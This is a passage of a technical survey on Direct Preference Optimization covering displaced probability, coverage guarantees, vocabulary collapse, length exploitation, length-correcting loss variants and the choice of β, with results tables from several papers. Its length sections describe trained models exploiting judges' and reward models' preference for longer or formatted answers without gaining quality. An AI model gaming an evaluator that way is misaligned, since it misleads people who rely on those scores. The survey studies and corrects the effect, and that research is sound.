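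An ordinary pair already has this freedom among the rated responses, as the subtraction shows, although Rafailov and colleagues present contradictory labels as a way to obtain it. Contradictory labels only make the best margin finite, whereas training on a single label would keep increasing it.

### Whether training uses this freedom

A tie in the loss does harm only if training ends at a bad policy, which depends on how the model represents responses. Suppose that A, B and C have independent scores, which the policy converts into probabilities. In the example with the reference (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), each step of plain gradient descent raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. C then loses probability, and the policy approaches (1, 0, 0). C can gain probability in this example only if updates to A and B also change C's score, as they can in a neural network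 with shared parameters.

Xu and colleagues tested small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. One response was best for each prompt, and the preference data covered only some of the comparisons. In one example that Xu and colleagues chose as an illustration, DPO raised the probability of an unrated response from 0.11 to 0.23, well short of the 0.9 in the constructed example. A reward model trained on the same data also scored some unrated responses too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept them unlikely, and PPO learned the best policy.

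Rafailov and colleagues studied a small recurrent network that chooses one of three actions at each of three steps, much as a language model chooses tokens, so there are 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned the network on three of these, then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC on a single preference pair made from two of the three, using β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. In general, a large share of the probability moved to a few sequences outside the pair, and the sequences in the pair often lost probability.

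The DPO results varied between runs, including in three more repetitions at β = 0.1, and the preferred sequence kept much of its probability in some runs. Such variation is expected when many policies have the same loss. The experiment shows that probability moves, but it does not show that the policy gets worse, because the tree has no measure of quality for the other sequences.

### The coverage each method needs

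Song and colleagues turn their coverage requirement into exact guarantees. Here ε is the average squared error of the learned rewards on responses from the reference policy:

| Method | Condition | Shortfall from the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | The ratio π(y\|x)/π_ref(y\|x) is at most C for every possible policy | At most proportional to C√ε |
| RLHF | Reward scores lie between −R and R, and the ratio is at most C′ for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β | At most proportional to C′√ε |

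C′ is never larger than C, and it can be much smaller.

DPO's condition must hold for every possible policy, including one that always writes the least likely response, so it amounts to requiring a reference probability of at least 1/C for every response. With N possible responses, at least one has a probability of 1/N or less, so C must be at least N. For continuations of 24 tokens, C must exceed 10^112, and the guarantee is useless unless ε is extremely small. Any success DPO has with language models must therefore come from generalization between responses, which this condition does not account for.

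Bounded scores limit RLHF much more tightly. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence of the best policy is at most 20, and no response can become more than e^20 (about 500 million) times as likely. A response that starts with probability 10^-20 therefore stays below 10^-11. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C′ can still be very large, because a policy can stay within a KL limit while making a few responses exponentially more likely.

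Song and colleagues criticize the example by Xu and colleagues for assuming that labels always agree, which bounded rewards rule out, and that errors in DPO's learned rewards can be arbitrarily large. Their own counterexample needs only a small error. If the implicit rewards of both rated responses are 0.1 too low at β = 0.1, those responses keep 37% of the total probability and the unrated response gets the other 63%. But the unrated response has a reference probability of zero, which is why they can prove that DPO's result may be infinitely bad. With a reference probability of 10^-20, the same shift is still possible and the policy is still very bad, but the KL divergence is about 28 instead of infinity.

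### When the shift is an improvement

Moving probability outside the data can also be correct, and it is necessary when the best response is missing from the pairs. Song and colleagues illustrate this with responses described by numerical features. The rewards they print point the wrong way for their conclusion, but the idea works once they are reversed. Suppose a policy scores each response by a weighted sum of two features, and the data contain one pair that prefers B to A:

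| Response | Features | True reward | Probability before DPO | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | (0, 1) | 1 | 33.3% | 1.6% |
| B (preferred) | (½, ½) | 5.5 | 33.3% | 11.7% |
| C (unrated) | (1, 0) | 10 | 33.3% | 86.7% |

The update raises the weight of the first feature and lowers the weight of the second by the same amount. This leaves B's score unchanged, lowers A's and raises C's. Once each weight has moved by 2, both rated responses are less likely than before and the policy mostly writes C, which is in fact the best response. The same pair would lead to the same policy if C were worthless. Whether the shift helps depends on whether the pattern in the rated responses holds for the unrated ones, and we can't tell that from the pairs alone.

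Song and colleagues confirmed the favourable case in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. They took 10,000 preference pairs from 50 of the responses and kept the best response out of the data. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response.

They then removed the features, so that nothing learned about one response applied to another, and compared only half of 500 responses. The unrated half gained probability on average under DPO, although the data contained no information about its quality. This is hard to explain if each response had an independent score and all started out equally likely. Each step of plain gradient descent would then raise one rated response's score as much as it lowered another's, which can only reduce the unrated half's share of the probability. The gain probably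 comes from some other detail of the training setup.

### Adding a penalty on the policy's own text

Restoring the KL penalty on text the policy writes would break the tie. Song and colleagues do this with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds the penalty to the DPO loss. The policy generates responses to the training prompts, and the method compares their probabilities under the policy and the reference. HyPO needs no reward model or new labels, but generating the text takes extra computation. In the three-response example, the penalty would be smaller for (0.98, 0, 0.02), which has a divergence of 0.68, than for (0.1, 0, 0.9), which has a divergence of 3.89.

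They trained two Pythia models on Reddit summaries for one epoch and had GPT-4 judge the results. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Model size | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL divergence | HyPO KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

The reduction in KL divergence is clear for both models. The gain in win rate is convincing for the larger model, but for the smaller one it is less than twice the standard deviation between runs. Song and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for answer length, HyPO won 30.7% of comparisons and DPO won 28.4%.

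Other fixes change the training signal. Guo and colleagues rewrite the DPO loss in a form that contains a regularizer, which they argue the standard implementation oversimplifies. Restoring the full regularizer removes the underdetermination, and their method, PRO, uses an efficient approximation of it. Fisch and colleagues train the policy to match a reward model's scores, which can also help. Since a reward model can score any response, the training data can include many that no person has compared, leaving fewer responses whose probabilities the loss does not constrain.

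### Meaningless code on CodeContests

Xu and colleagues found that DPO failed completely with Code Llama, a 34-billion-parameter programming model, on competitive programming problems from the CodeContests dataset. They built preference pairs from the correct and incorrect programs that come with each problem. To test a model, they generated 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted ten to the hidden tests.

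The fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the test problems before preference training. After one epoch of DPO, it solved no problems in either the validation or the test set, and many of its outputs were meaningless fragments of code. PPO, with a reward for code that passed the tests, improved on the fine-tuned model.

A policy that had lowered the probability of incorrect programs without learning to write correct ones would produce this result. But Xu and colleagues do not report how the probabilities of the programs in the pairs changed, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Their pairs came from the dataset rather than the model, which may have made the problem worse. An iterative version of DPO, trained on the model's own programs, avoided the total breakdown but still solved only 3.2% of the test problems.

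### Vocabulary collapse

In *ECHO* (October 2026), Li, Javanmardi and colleagues study why a model breaks down into repeating a single token, and trace the breakdown to a change inside the network. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to rank lists of four responses about driving situations, using a loss that compares the average log-probability per token and has no reference policy. After 504 steps, the model put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but 96% of the answers it generated were degenerate, and almost all of them repeated the fragment "textt".

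Training shifted the hidden embeddings by nearly the same vector at every position, for every prompt, and in both preferred and rejected responses. Li and colleagues call this vector the common-mode offset. It changes the log-probabilities of both responses by almost the same amount, so a loss based on their difference does little to limit its growth. In four runs that collapsed, the offset alone lowered both log-probabilities by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 on average.

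The offset also raises the score of any token whose vector points in a similar direction. That token gets the highest score wherever the increase exceeds the lead of the original model's first choice. Li and colleagues call the ratio of the increase to the lead the dose, so an increase of 30 against a lead of 20 is a dose of 1.5. They checked 510 snapshots from training runs and found none in which a token had the highest score at a majority of positions while the median dose was below 1.

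Two interventions are evidence that the offset helps cause the collapse. Adding the offset to the original model made the same token dominate on every held-out prompt, while adding random vectors of equal length had no such effect. In the collapsed model, subtracting half of the offset's contribution to the token scores cut the share of degenerate answers on 60 prompts from 100% to zero, but the model still did not answer in the intended format.

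The collapse also occurred in models other than Llama 2. Li and colleagues trained 17 base models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, some for up to six times as long as the first run. Fourteen collapsed, twelve onto a single token and two onto variants of one word, such as "crash".

Standard DPO did not collapse. The table compares losses on Llama 2 trained with UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO also averages log-probabilities per token and has no reference policy.

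| Loss | Training length | Gap per token at which the push fades | Dose | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, β = 0.12 | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 1× | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each loss keeps widening the gap between the two responses. The gradient weight falls to about 1% of its initial value once the margin reaches 5. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so at β = 0.1 it needs a total gap of 50 to reach that margin, or about 0.3 per token in a response of average length. The per-token loss needs a gap of 42 on every token. Adding a reference policy to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse, so DPO's protection does not come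 from the reference. A much smaller β would weaken this protection, because DPO would then need a larger gap.

DPO also develops an offset of this kind, which was about three times as long after the longer run, but it does not strongly favour any token. Even after the longer run, a reward model scored the DPO model's answers above the base model's on 66% of prompts. Vocabulary collapse has therefore been documented for related losses, but not for DPO at its usual settings. The starting model also matters, since SimPO did not collapse when Li and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned model. After the longer run, however, two reward models scored that SimPO model's answers above the starting model's on only about a third of prompts.

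This damage did not show up as lower ranking accuracy. Across 17 UltraFeedback runs, models that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to have lower win rates against the base model, as scored by a reward model (rank correlation −0.78).

Remedies for likelihood displacement did not remove the problem either. After three times the original training on the driving data, models trained with an SFT loss or DPO-Positive still moved 71% and 81% of the displaced probability, respectively, to one token. Li and colleagues' remedy keeps the SFT loss, subtracts the offset when computing the loss on rejected responses, and penalizes the offset's length or its effect on token scores. With this remedy, no token received more than 20% of the displaced probability in the four models they tested, and the models still ranked 94–96% of unseen pairs correctly.

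## Answers that grow longer without getting better

When DPO lowers the probability of the rated responses, some of that probability shifts to longer text. After DPO, a model usually writes longer answers than before, and they are often longer than is typical of its preference data. Length exploitation is an increase in length beyond what those data support, without a matching gain in quality.

Longer answers are sometimes better, because a complete explanation takes more words than a partial one. A model that writes more because people preferred complete explanations has learned what it should. But a person or model comparing two answers may favour the longer one whatever it contains, so a rising win rate can reflect the judge's preference for length rather than better answers. Showing that a model exploits length therefore requires both measuring length and comparing quality in a way that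 length alone cannot affect.

### Slightly longer in the data, twice as long in the output

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, were the first to study the problem in DPO. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue dataset and on Reddit summaries. People had preferred slightly longer responses in both:

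| Dataset | Preferred, mean tokens | Rejected, mean tokens | Preferred, median | Rejected, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 79.6 | 75.7 | 57 | 51 |
| Summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 36 | 34 |

In the training data, preferred responses are on average only 5% longer than rejected ones in dialogue and 8% longer in summaries. These differences are small compared with the spread of lengths (standard deviations of about 74 and 14 tokens). Yet the DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average as the responses in the data, and a smaller β made them even longer.

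In a dialogue run at β = 0.1, the answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same time. After that, the answers kept getting longer and the policy kept moving away from the reference, but the win rate did not improve. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO quickly teaches the model to write longer answers, which GPT-4 rewards, and then fails to teach it subtler features. If so, length also explains part of the early peak in output quality that other DPO runs show.

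The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the preferred and rejected responses in the training dataset. But on answers that the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30–46% of the variance in the implicit reward. Testing the reward only on the training pairs would therefore have missed its dependence on length in new text.

Rafailov and colleagues repeated this regression with three sizes of Pythia model on Reddit summaries. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 2.8- and 6.9-billion ones. It also explained more when the policy stayed close to the reference. This is compatible with answers being longer at small β, where the policy can move further from the reference, because length can explain a large share of the reward's variance even when that variance is small. The researchers suggest that a model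 with little capacity, or little room to move from the reference, relies on the simplest features that separate the responses, such as length.

However, part of the correlation between length and implicit reward in both studies comes from how the reward is calculated. The log-ratio, averaged over text that the policy writes, is a KL divergence, and each additional token increases it on average. Longer answers would therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward even if training had done nothing to favour length. The doubling in answer length is better evidence of exploitation than the regression.

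### Sums that grow with length

Biased data are one source of long answers. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the loss is another. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so the same change per token adds up to a larger change in a longer response.

Suppose one response has 200 tokens and the other has 100, and training has changed the log-probability of every token in both by the same amount. Per token, the model favours neither response, but at β = 0.1 DPO still has a margin:

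| Log-ratio per token | Preferred response | Preferred minus rejected log-ratio | Margin | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 200 tokens | 10 − 5 | +0.5 | 0.38 |
| +0.05 | 100 tokens | 5 − 10 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| −0.05 | 200 tokens | −10 + 5 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| −0.05 | 100 tokens | −5 + 10 | +0.5 | 0.38 |

Lu and colleagues, who describe the first two rows, argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the preferred response is longer and underestimates it when the preferred response is shorter, so pairs with a longer preferred response dominate the updates. The last column complicates this account, because a larger margin lowers a pair's weight, although a long response still contributes more terms to the gradient, one for each token. Once likelihood displacement has made both log-ratios negative, the inflated margin belongs to pairs with a shorter preferred response. The sum lets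 length distort the margin, but we cannot tell from the algebra alone whether a training run will make answers longer or shorter.

In their experiment, they trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on the full UltraFeedback dataset and on two subsets of 27,000 pairs, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They also trained it with SamPO, their own version of the DPO loss, which counts the same number of tokens from each response. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, including maths, knowledge and instruction following. Before preference training, the model scored 49.7.

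| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO badly damaged the model when the shorter response was always the preferred one. The model scored 6% on the instruction-following benchmark, compared with 38% after training on the other subset. Training with SamPO on the same shorter-preferred pairs left the average score at its starting level, so most of the damage must have come from how DPO counts tokens, not from the pairs.

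*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) derives a bias towards length from a factor that cancels out of the parameter updates, so this factor cannot explain why answers grow. The factor is the ratio of the loss's sensitivities to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. It equals π_l/π_w, which *3D-Properties* also used to explain falling probabilities. Long responses are much less probable than short ones, so the loss is far more sensitive to the probability of the longer response. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a 200-token response would be about 10^30 times less probable than a 100-token one.

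### The end-of-text token

A language model stops writing when it produces a special end-of-text token, so lowering the probability of that one token can lengthen every answer. A model that stops with a probability of 50% after each paragraph writes two paragraphs on average. If training lowers the log-probability of stopping by 1, the probability falls to 18% and the average rises to 5.4 paragraphs.

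Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback at several values of β and compared the average log-probability of each token with its value under the reference policy. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-text token's log-probability fell the most, and it fell further at smaller β. Answers generally grew longer as β decreased, averaging 359 tokens at β = 0.01 compared with 205 before DPO.

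Liu and colleagues did not test whether restoring the end-of-text token's probability would make the answers shorter again, so they did not show how much of the growth in length is caused by the drop in that probability. But the loss does not always penalize such a drop. Every complete response ends with one end-of-text token, and if its log-probability falls equally in both responses of a pair, the two changes cancel in the margin and leave the loss on that pair unchanged.

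### Correcting win rates for length

To compare fixes, researchers need a measure of quality that does not favor longer answers. GPT-4, long the usual judge, did favor them. Park and colleagues cite an earlier test of 13-billion-parameter models in which the win rates GPT-4 assigned correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in the answers.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects win rates for answer length with a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model that wrote the answer, the instruction, and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting the length term to zero gives the win rate the model would be expected to have if its answers were as long as its opponent's. For example, if a model's log-odds of winning are 0.9 and length contributes 0.5 of that, its raw win rate is 71% and its length-controlled win rate is 60%.

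The length correction brings AlpacaEval 2 closer to the preferences of real users. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it raises the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. But the regression used for the correction does not identify why the judge preferred longer answers. If they won because they were more complete, the correction removes credit they deserved.

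Newer judges do not all share GPT-4's taste. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs in which one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
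| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are compatible with no bias. In another 25 pairs, one answer was a cut-off version of the other, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. They can therefore recognise when extra length is justified, although three of them also reward padding. Four of the five also had a strong bias towards Markdown formatting, with scores between 0.40 and 0.76. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so these scores may not hold for the newest models.

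Reward models also differ in whether they favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often they chose a correct solution to a grade-school maths problem over an incorrect one. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older network, did so 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. Four newer reward models did better when the correct solution was concise. Of these, one from AllenAI had the largest gap, scoring 56% with verbose correct solutions and 81% with concise ones. The preference for concise solutions may not extend from maths to open-ended chat, but researchers can no longer assume that every automatic judge favours length.

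### Five changes to the loss

Most fixes replace the DPO margin with a quantity that depends less on length, or that discounts pairs where the longer response was preferred. The table shows five of them applied to the earlier example, with responses of 200 and 100 tokens, a log-ratio of +0.05 for every token, and β = 0.1. L_w and L_l are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses in tokens.

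| Method | Value that replaces the margin | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | r_w − r_l | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.01 | r_w − r_l + α(L_w − L_l) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| SimPO | (β/L_w) log π_θ(y_w\|x) − (β/L_l) log π_θ(y_l\|x) − γ | −γ | −γ |
| SamPO | r_w − r_l, from equal numbers of randomly drawn tokens | 0 | 0 |
| LD-DPO, α = 0.5 | r_w − r_l, with tokens past the shorter length scaled by α | 0.25 | −0.25 |
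| POET | r_w − r_l, after cutting both responses to the shorter length | 0 | 0 |

SimPO has no log-ratios, so its row assumes the two responses have the same average log-probability per token. The LD-DPO row assumes the scaling also applies to the reference policy.

#### A length penalty (R-DPO)

Park and colleagues subtract α from the reward for each token in the RLHF objective and then repeat DPO's derivation. The penalty appears in the loss as the term α(L_w − L_l). When the preferred response is longer, this term is positive and reduces the pair's gradient weight, so the model learns less from wins that length might explain. In the example, the weight is 0.18 when the longer response won and 0.82 when the shorter one did. At the optimum, each extra token divides a response's odds by e^(α/β). With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, 100 extra tokens reduce them by a factor of about 22,000.

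R-DPO brought answer lengths much closer to the SFT model's. At the same β, its win rates were not significantly different from DPO's, even though GPT-4's judgments are biased towards long answers. When Park and colleagues compared runs with equally long answers, R-DPO runs with a small β did about 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries than DPO runs at β = 0.5. The R-DPO runs had also moved further from the reference policy, so length is not simply a proxy for KL divergence. In the two-epoch dialogue run, R-DPO's win rate improved steadily and ended above DPO's, with answers little more than half as long and a KL divergence less than 40% of DPO's.

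#### Averages per token (SimPO)

SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token. Its loss, as given in *RainbowPO* (2024), includes a target γ for the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. *SimPO* (2024) reports that a model trained this way scored preferred responses higher than rejected ones, whether they were longer or shorter. Without the division by length, the score correlated much more strongly with length, and the model scored the rejected response higher when the preferred one was shorter.

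SimPO averages its score per token, which removes the reward for length but still lets answers become shorter or longer during training. Lu and colleagues found that it cut a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's dialogue answers to an average of 15 tokens. In one example, the model replied only "Sure!" where the preferred response offered to send links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, so on this task the judge favored short answers that left out useful content. On Reddit summaries, SimPO won only 33% of comparisons. But with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Xiao and colleagues measured longer answers after SimPO than after DPO.

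#### Equal numbers of tokens (SamPO)

SamPO randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one has, and sums the log-ratios over those. Lu and colleagues chose sampling over averaging because an average hides the variation between tokens. On Tulu 2, the length-controlled win rate was 17.6% for SamPO, 15.0% for DPO and 14.5% for a version that averaged the log-ratios and rescaled the result to the size of the original sums. Average answer length rose from 262 tokens to 372 with DPO and to 339 with SamPO, so sampling prevented less than a third of the growth.

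On dialogue, SamPO's answers were less than half as long as DPO's (113 tokens against 250) and won more often. On summaries, its answers were longer than DPO's (70 tokens against 54) and again won more often. Lu and colleagues also tested SamPO on a 72-billion-parameter model with human annotators, who judged 78% of its answers acceptable, compared with 72% for DPO. This supports the claim that SamPO improves quality, without relying on a model as judge.

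#### Discounting the excess (LD-DPO)

Liu, Bai and colleagues multiply the log-probabilities of tokens beyond the shorter response's length by α. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO, while 0 ignores the excess altogether. They trained six models on UltraFeedback and compared the repairs on AlpacaEval 2. These are the results for two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Base: length-controlled win rate | Base: tokens | Instruct: length-controlled win rate | Instruct: tokens |
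|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 167 | 38.3% | 326 |
| DPO | 12.6% | 235 | 40.2% | 393 |
| R-DPO | 12.2% | 155 | 41.1% | 318 |
| SimPO | 10.0% | 194 | 39.1% | 374 |
| SamPO | 14.6% | 200 | 40.8% | 368 |
| LD-DPO | 16.8% | 144 | 44.0% | 308 |

LD-DPO had the best length-controlled win rate for all six models. But the comparison gave it an advantage, because the team tried ten values of α for LD-DPO and lists only one setting each for R-DPO and SimPO. How much DPO lengthens answers also depends on details of the setup. Lu and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 Instruct model on the same dataset, and the length of its answers barely changed (421 tokens before, 422 after). They credit the model's extensive earlier training, but that cannot be the whole explanation if Liu, Bai and colleagues saw the same model's answers grow by a fifth.

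For Llama 3 Instruct, the best α was 0.5. Most of the shortening came from lowering α from 1 to 0.5, and going lower reduced quality without saving many tokens. Liu, Bai and colleagues conclude that some of the extra length is justified because it reflects real preferences. The best α was 0.3 for Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters and 0.6 for Qwen2 Instruct with 7 billion, which they take as a sign that more capable models are less sensitive to length. Llama 2 was the largest of the three models but also the weakest, so ability probably matters more than size.

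#### Cutting the longer response (POET)

Xiao and colleagues cut the longer response to the length of the shorter one before training. They designed this method, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training, to make a model learn more from the first tokens of a response, because early mistakes affect everything that follows. It doesn't change the loss or add a setting to tune.

| Model | Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Answer length |
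|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base 7B | DPO | 12.9% | 10.6% | 1,569 |
| | DPO with POET | 24.7% | 17.7% | 1,401 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | DPO | 65.9% | 63.3% | 1,998 |
| | DPO with POET | 70.4% | 58.2% | 1,615 |
| Mistral Base 7B | SimPO | 20.0% | 18.0% | 1,777 |
| | SimPO with POET | 24.2% | 23.7% | 1,939 |

For Llama 3 Instruct, POET's answers were 19% shorter than DPO's, so their raw win rate was lower, but their win rate was higher once the regression had removed the effect of length. With SimPO, POET made the answers longer, but both win rates rose, so the added length does not count as exploitation.

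Making the two responses equal in length seems to matter more than shortening them. When Xiao and colleagues cut each response to half its own length, DPO's length-controlled win rate on Mistral rose from 12.9% to 17.2%. Cutting both to half the length of the shorter one raised it to 24.9%. SamPO reached 22.4% in the same setting, with somewhat shorter answers than POET's.

Truncation works only if the better response is already better at the point where it is cut. A reward model ranked the truncated responses the same way as the full ones in 91–99% of pairs. Xiao and colleagues link POET's benefit to this agreement, because POET lowered SimPO's length-controlled win rate by 2.8 points in a setting with 94% agreement and raised it where agreement was above 98%. But POET helped DPO most in the Mistral setting, where agreement was lowest, at 91%. Xiao and colleagues also warn against using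 the method when the end of a response decides its quality, as the final answer does in a maths problem.

### What remains after correcting for length

Controlling length does not stop overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on summaries with and without R-DPO's penalty at different KL budgets. With the penalty, the win rate still rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference, and the decline may have been worse than without it. Park and colleagues saw steady improvement over two epochs, but only for a single β on the dialogue data, so their result does not contradict this. A policy trained with a length penalty can still exploit other features.

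Models can also exploit formatting. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained two models on MultiPref, a dataset with about 31,000 judgments by 227 human annotators. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. With R-DPO at α = 0.02, a value from earlier work, the smaller model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens. The share of answers with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO and 58% before preference training.

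Bias-Adjusted DPO estimates how much annotators favor longer responses. It adds a parameter θ to the margin when the preferred response is longer and subtracts θ when the rejected response is longer. As with R-DPO, a positive θ reduces what the model learns from pairs in which the longer response is preferred, but θ is learned from the data along with the policy.

The table compares the repairs on held-out prompts. The accuracy gap is the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting annotators' choices between responses of clearly different length, minus its accuracy on other pairs. A positive gap means that the policy has learned to prefer longer responses, and a negative gap suggests that it now favours short ones too much.

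| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B: tokens | Accuracy gap | Llama 3.1 8B: tokens | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO, one θ for all annotators | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

In this 2026 test, DPO still lengthened answers by 33% on one model and 22% on the other, less than the doubling in the first experiments. SamPO did not shorten them on either model. BA-DPO removed about half of the growth and left gaps close to zero. Its effect on quality is harder to assess, because the reward model that scored the 8-billion-parameter models ranked the methods almost exactly by answer length. BA-DPO scored 6.1 and DPO 6.5, and Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this difference from the difference in length.

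They also prove that preference labels cannot determine how much length is worth. If every annotator were slightly more biased towards long responses than the model assumes, and long responses were correspondingly less valuable, the predicted probability of every judgment would be the same. Preference pairs can show that people chose the longer response 73% of the time, but someone has to decide on grounds other than the data whether the extra length justified that choice.

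## Dependence on the reference policy

Answers grow longest when β is small, because the reference policy then constrains the trained model least. Many other DPO results also depend on the reference. A team has to decide how strongly the reference should constrain the trained model, which is set by β, as well as which model to use as the reference and whether to use one at all. The choice of β also affects comparisons on the other two questions, because a DPO run with a badly tuned β can lose to a method it would otherwise beat.

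### How strong the hold should be

Liu and colleagues, who had linked long answers to the end-of-text token, also measured quality at five values of β. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. One was the fine-tuned Mistral model from which Zephyr was built, and the other was Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2. Each model served as its own reference. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

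| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate text |

The published recipes for both models used β = 0.1, which is five to ten times the best value in this test. But the best value is close to values that harm the model. Halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered Mistral's score by almost 4 points. For Tulu, lowering β from 0.02 to 0.01 brought the score below its pre-DPO level, and halving β again made the model's output unusable.

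Differences between neighbouring rows are often too small to trust. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports standard errors of about 0.8 points for similar scores on this benchmark, so Mistral's results at 0.02 and 0.01 are a tie. Liu and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint by its validation loss, which is a poor guide to win rate. The runs at small β might have scored higher with better checkpoints, since quality tends to peak early in such runs.

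The best β also varies between models. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, tried seven values from 0.005 to 1 on four models. The best was 0.05 for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and 0.01 for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. For the base versions of these two models, which they had fine-tuned on public chat data, the best was 0.005, the same value that badly degraded Tulu. They tried nothing lower, so the optimum for the base models may be lower still. They trained for one epoch, while Liu and colleagues trained for up to three, which may explain part of the difference.

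Liu and colleagues' comparison of token probabilities before and after DPO also suggests why the method is so sensitive to β. Most tokens' probabilities changed moderately, but a few changed enormously, and a smaller β increased the number of these extreme shifts. A token whose log-probability falls by 10 becomes about 22,000 times less likely. The KL penalty applies to the response as a whole, so a few tokens can still account for most of the change. Liu and colleagues suspect that the extreme shifts make the model unstable, but they did not test this by limiting the shifts directly.

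### Adapting β to the data

Standard DPO uses the same β for every pair, although some pairs have clearer labels than others. *β-DPO* (2024) starts from a base value, usually 0.1, and adjusts it for each batch, using the gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses in each pair as a sign of the pair's quality. The method is also designed to limit the influence of outliers. A separate β for each pair would reflect differences in quality more closely, but the paper rejects this option because it can make training unstable.

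*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* argues that sharing one β across a batch gives up the original idea of choosing β for each pair. Its method, ε-DPO, checks how the model's preference between the two responses in a pair would change if β were slightly larger or smaller, and adjusts β for that pair accordingly. This requires no extra model. *LSC-DPO* (2026) continues this line of work with a rule that controls the strength of the learning signal during training, and compares it with both earlier methods and with β schedules fixed in advance.

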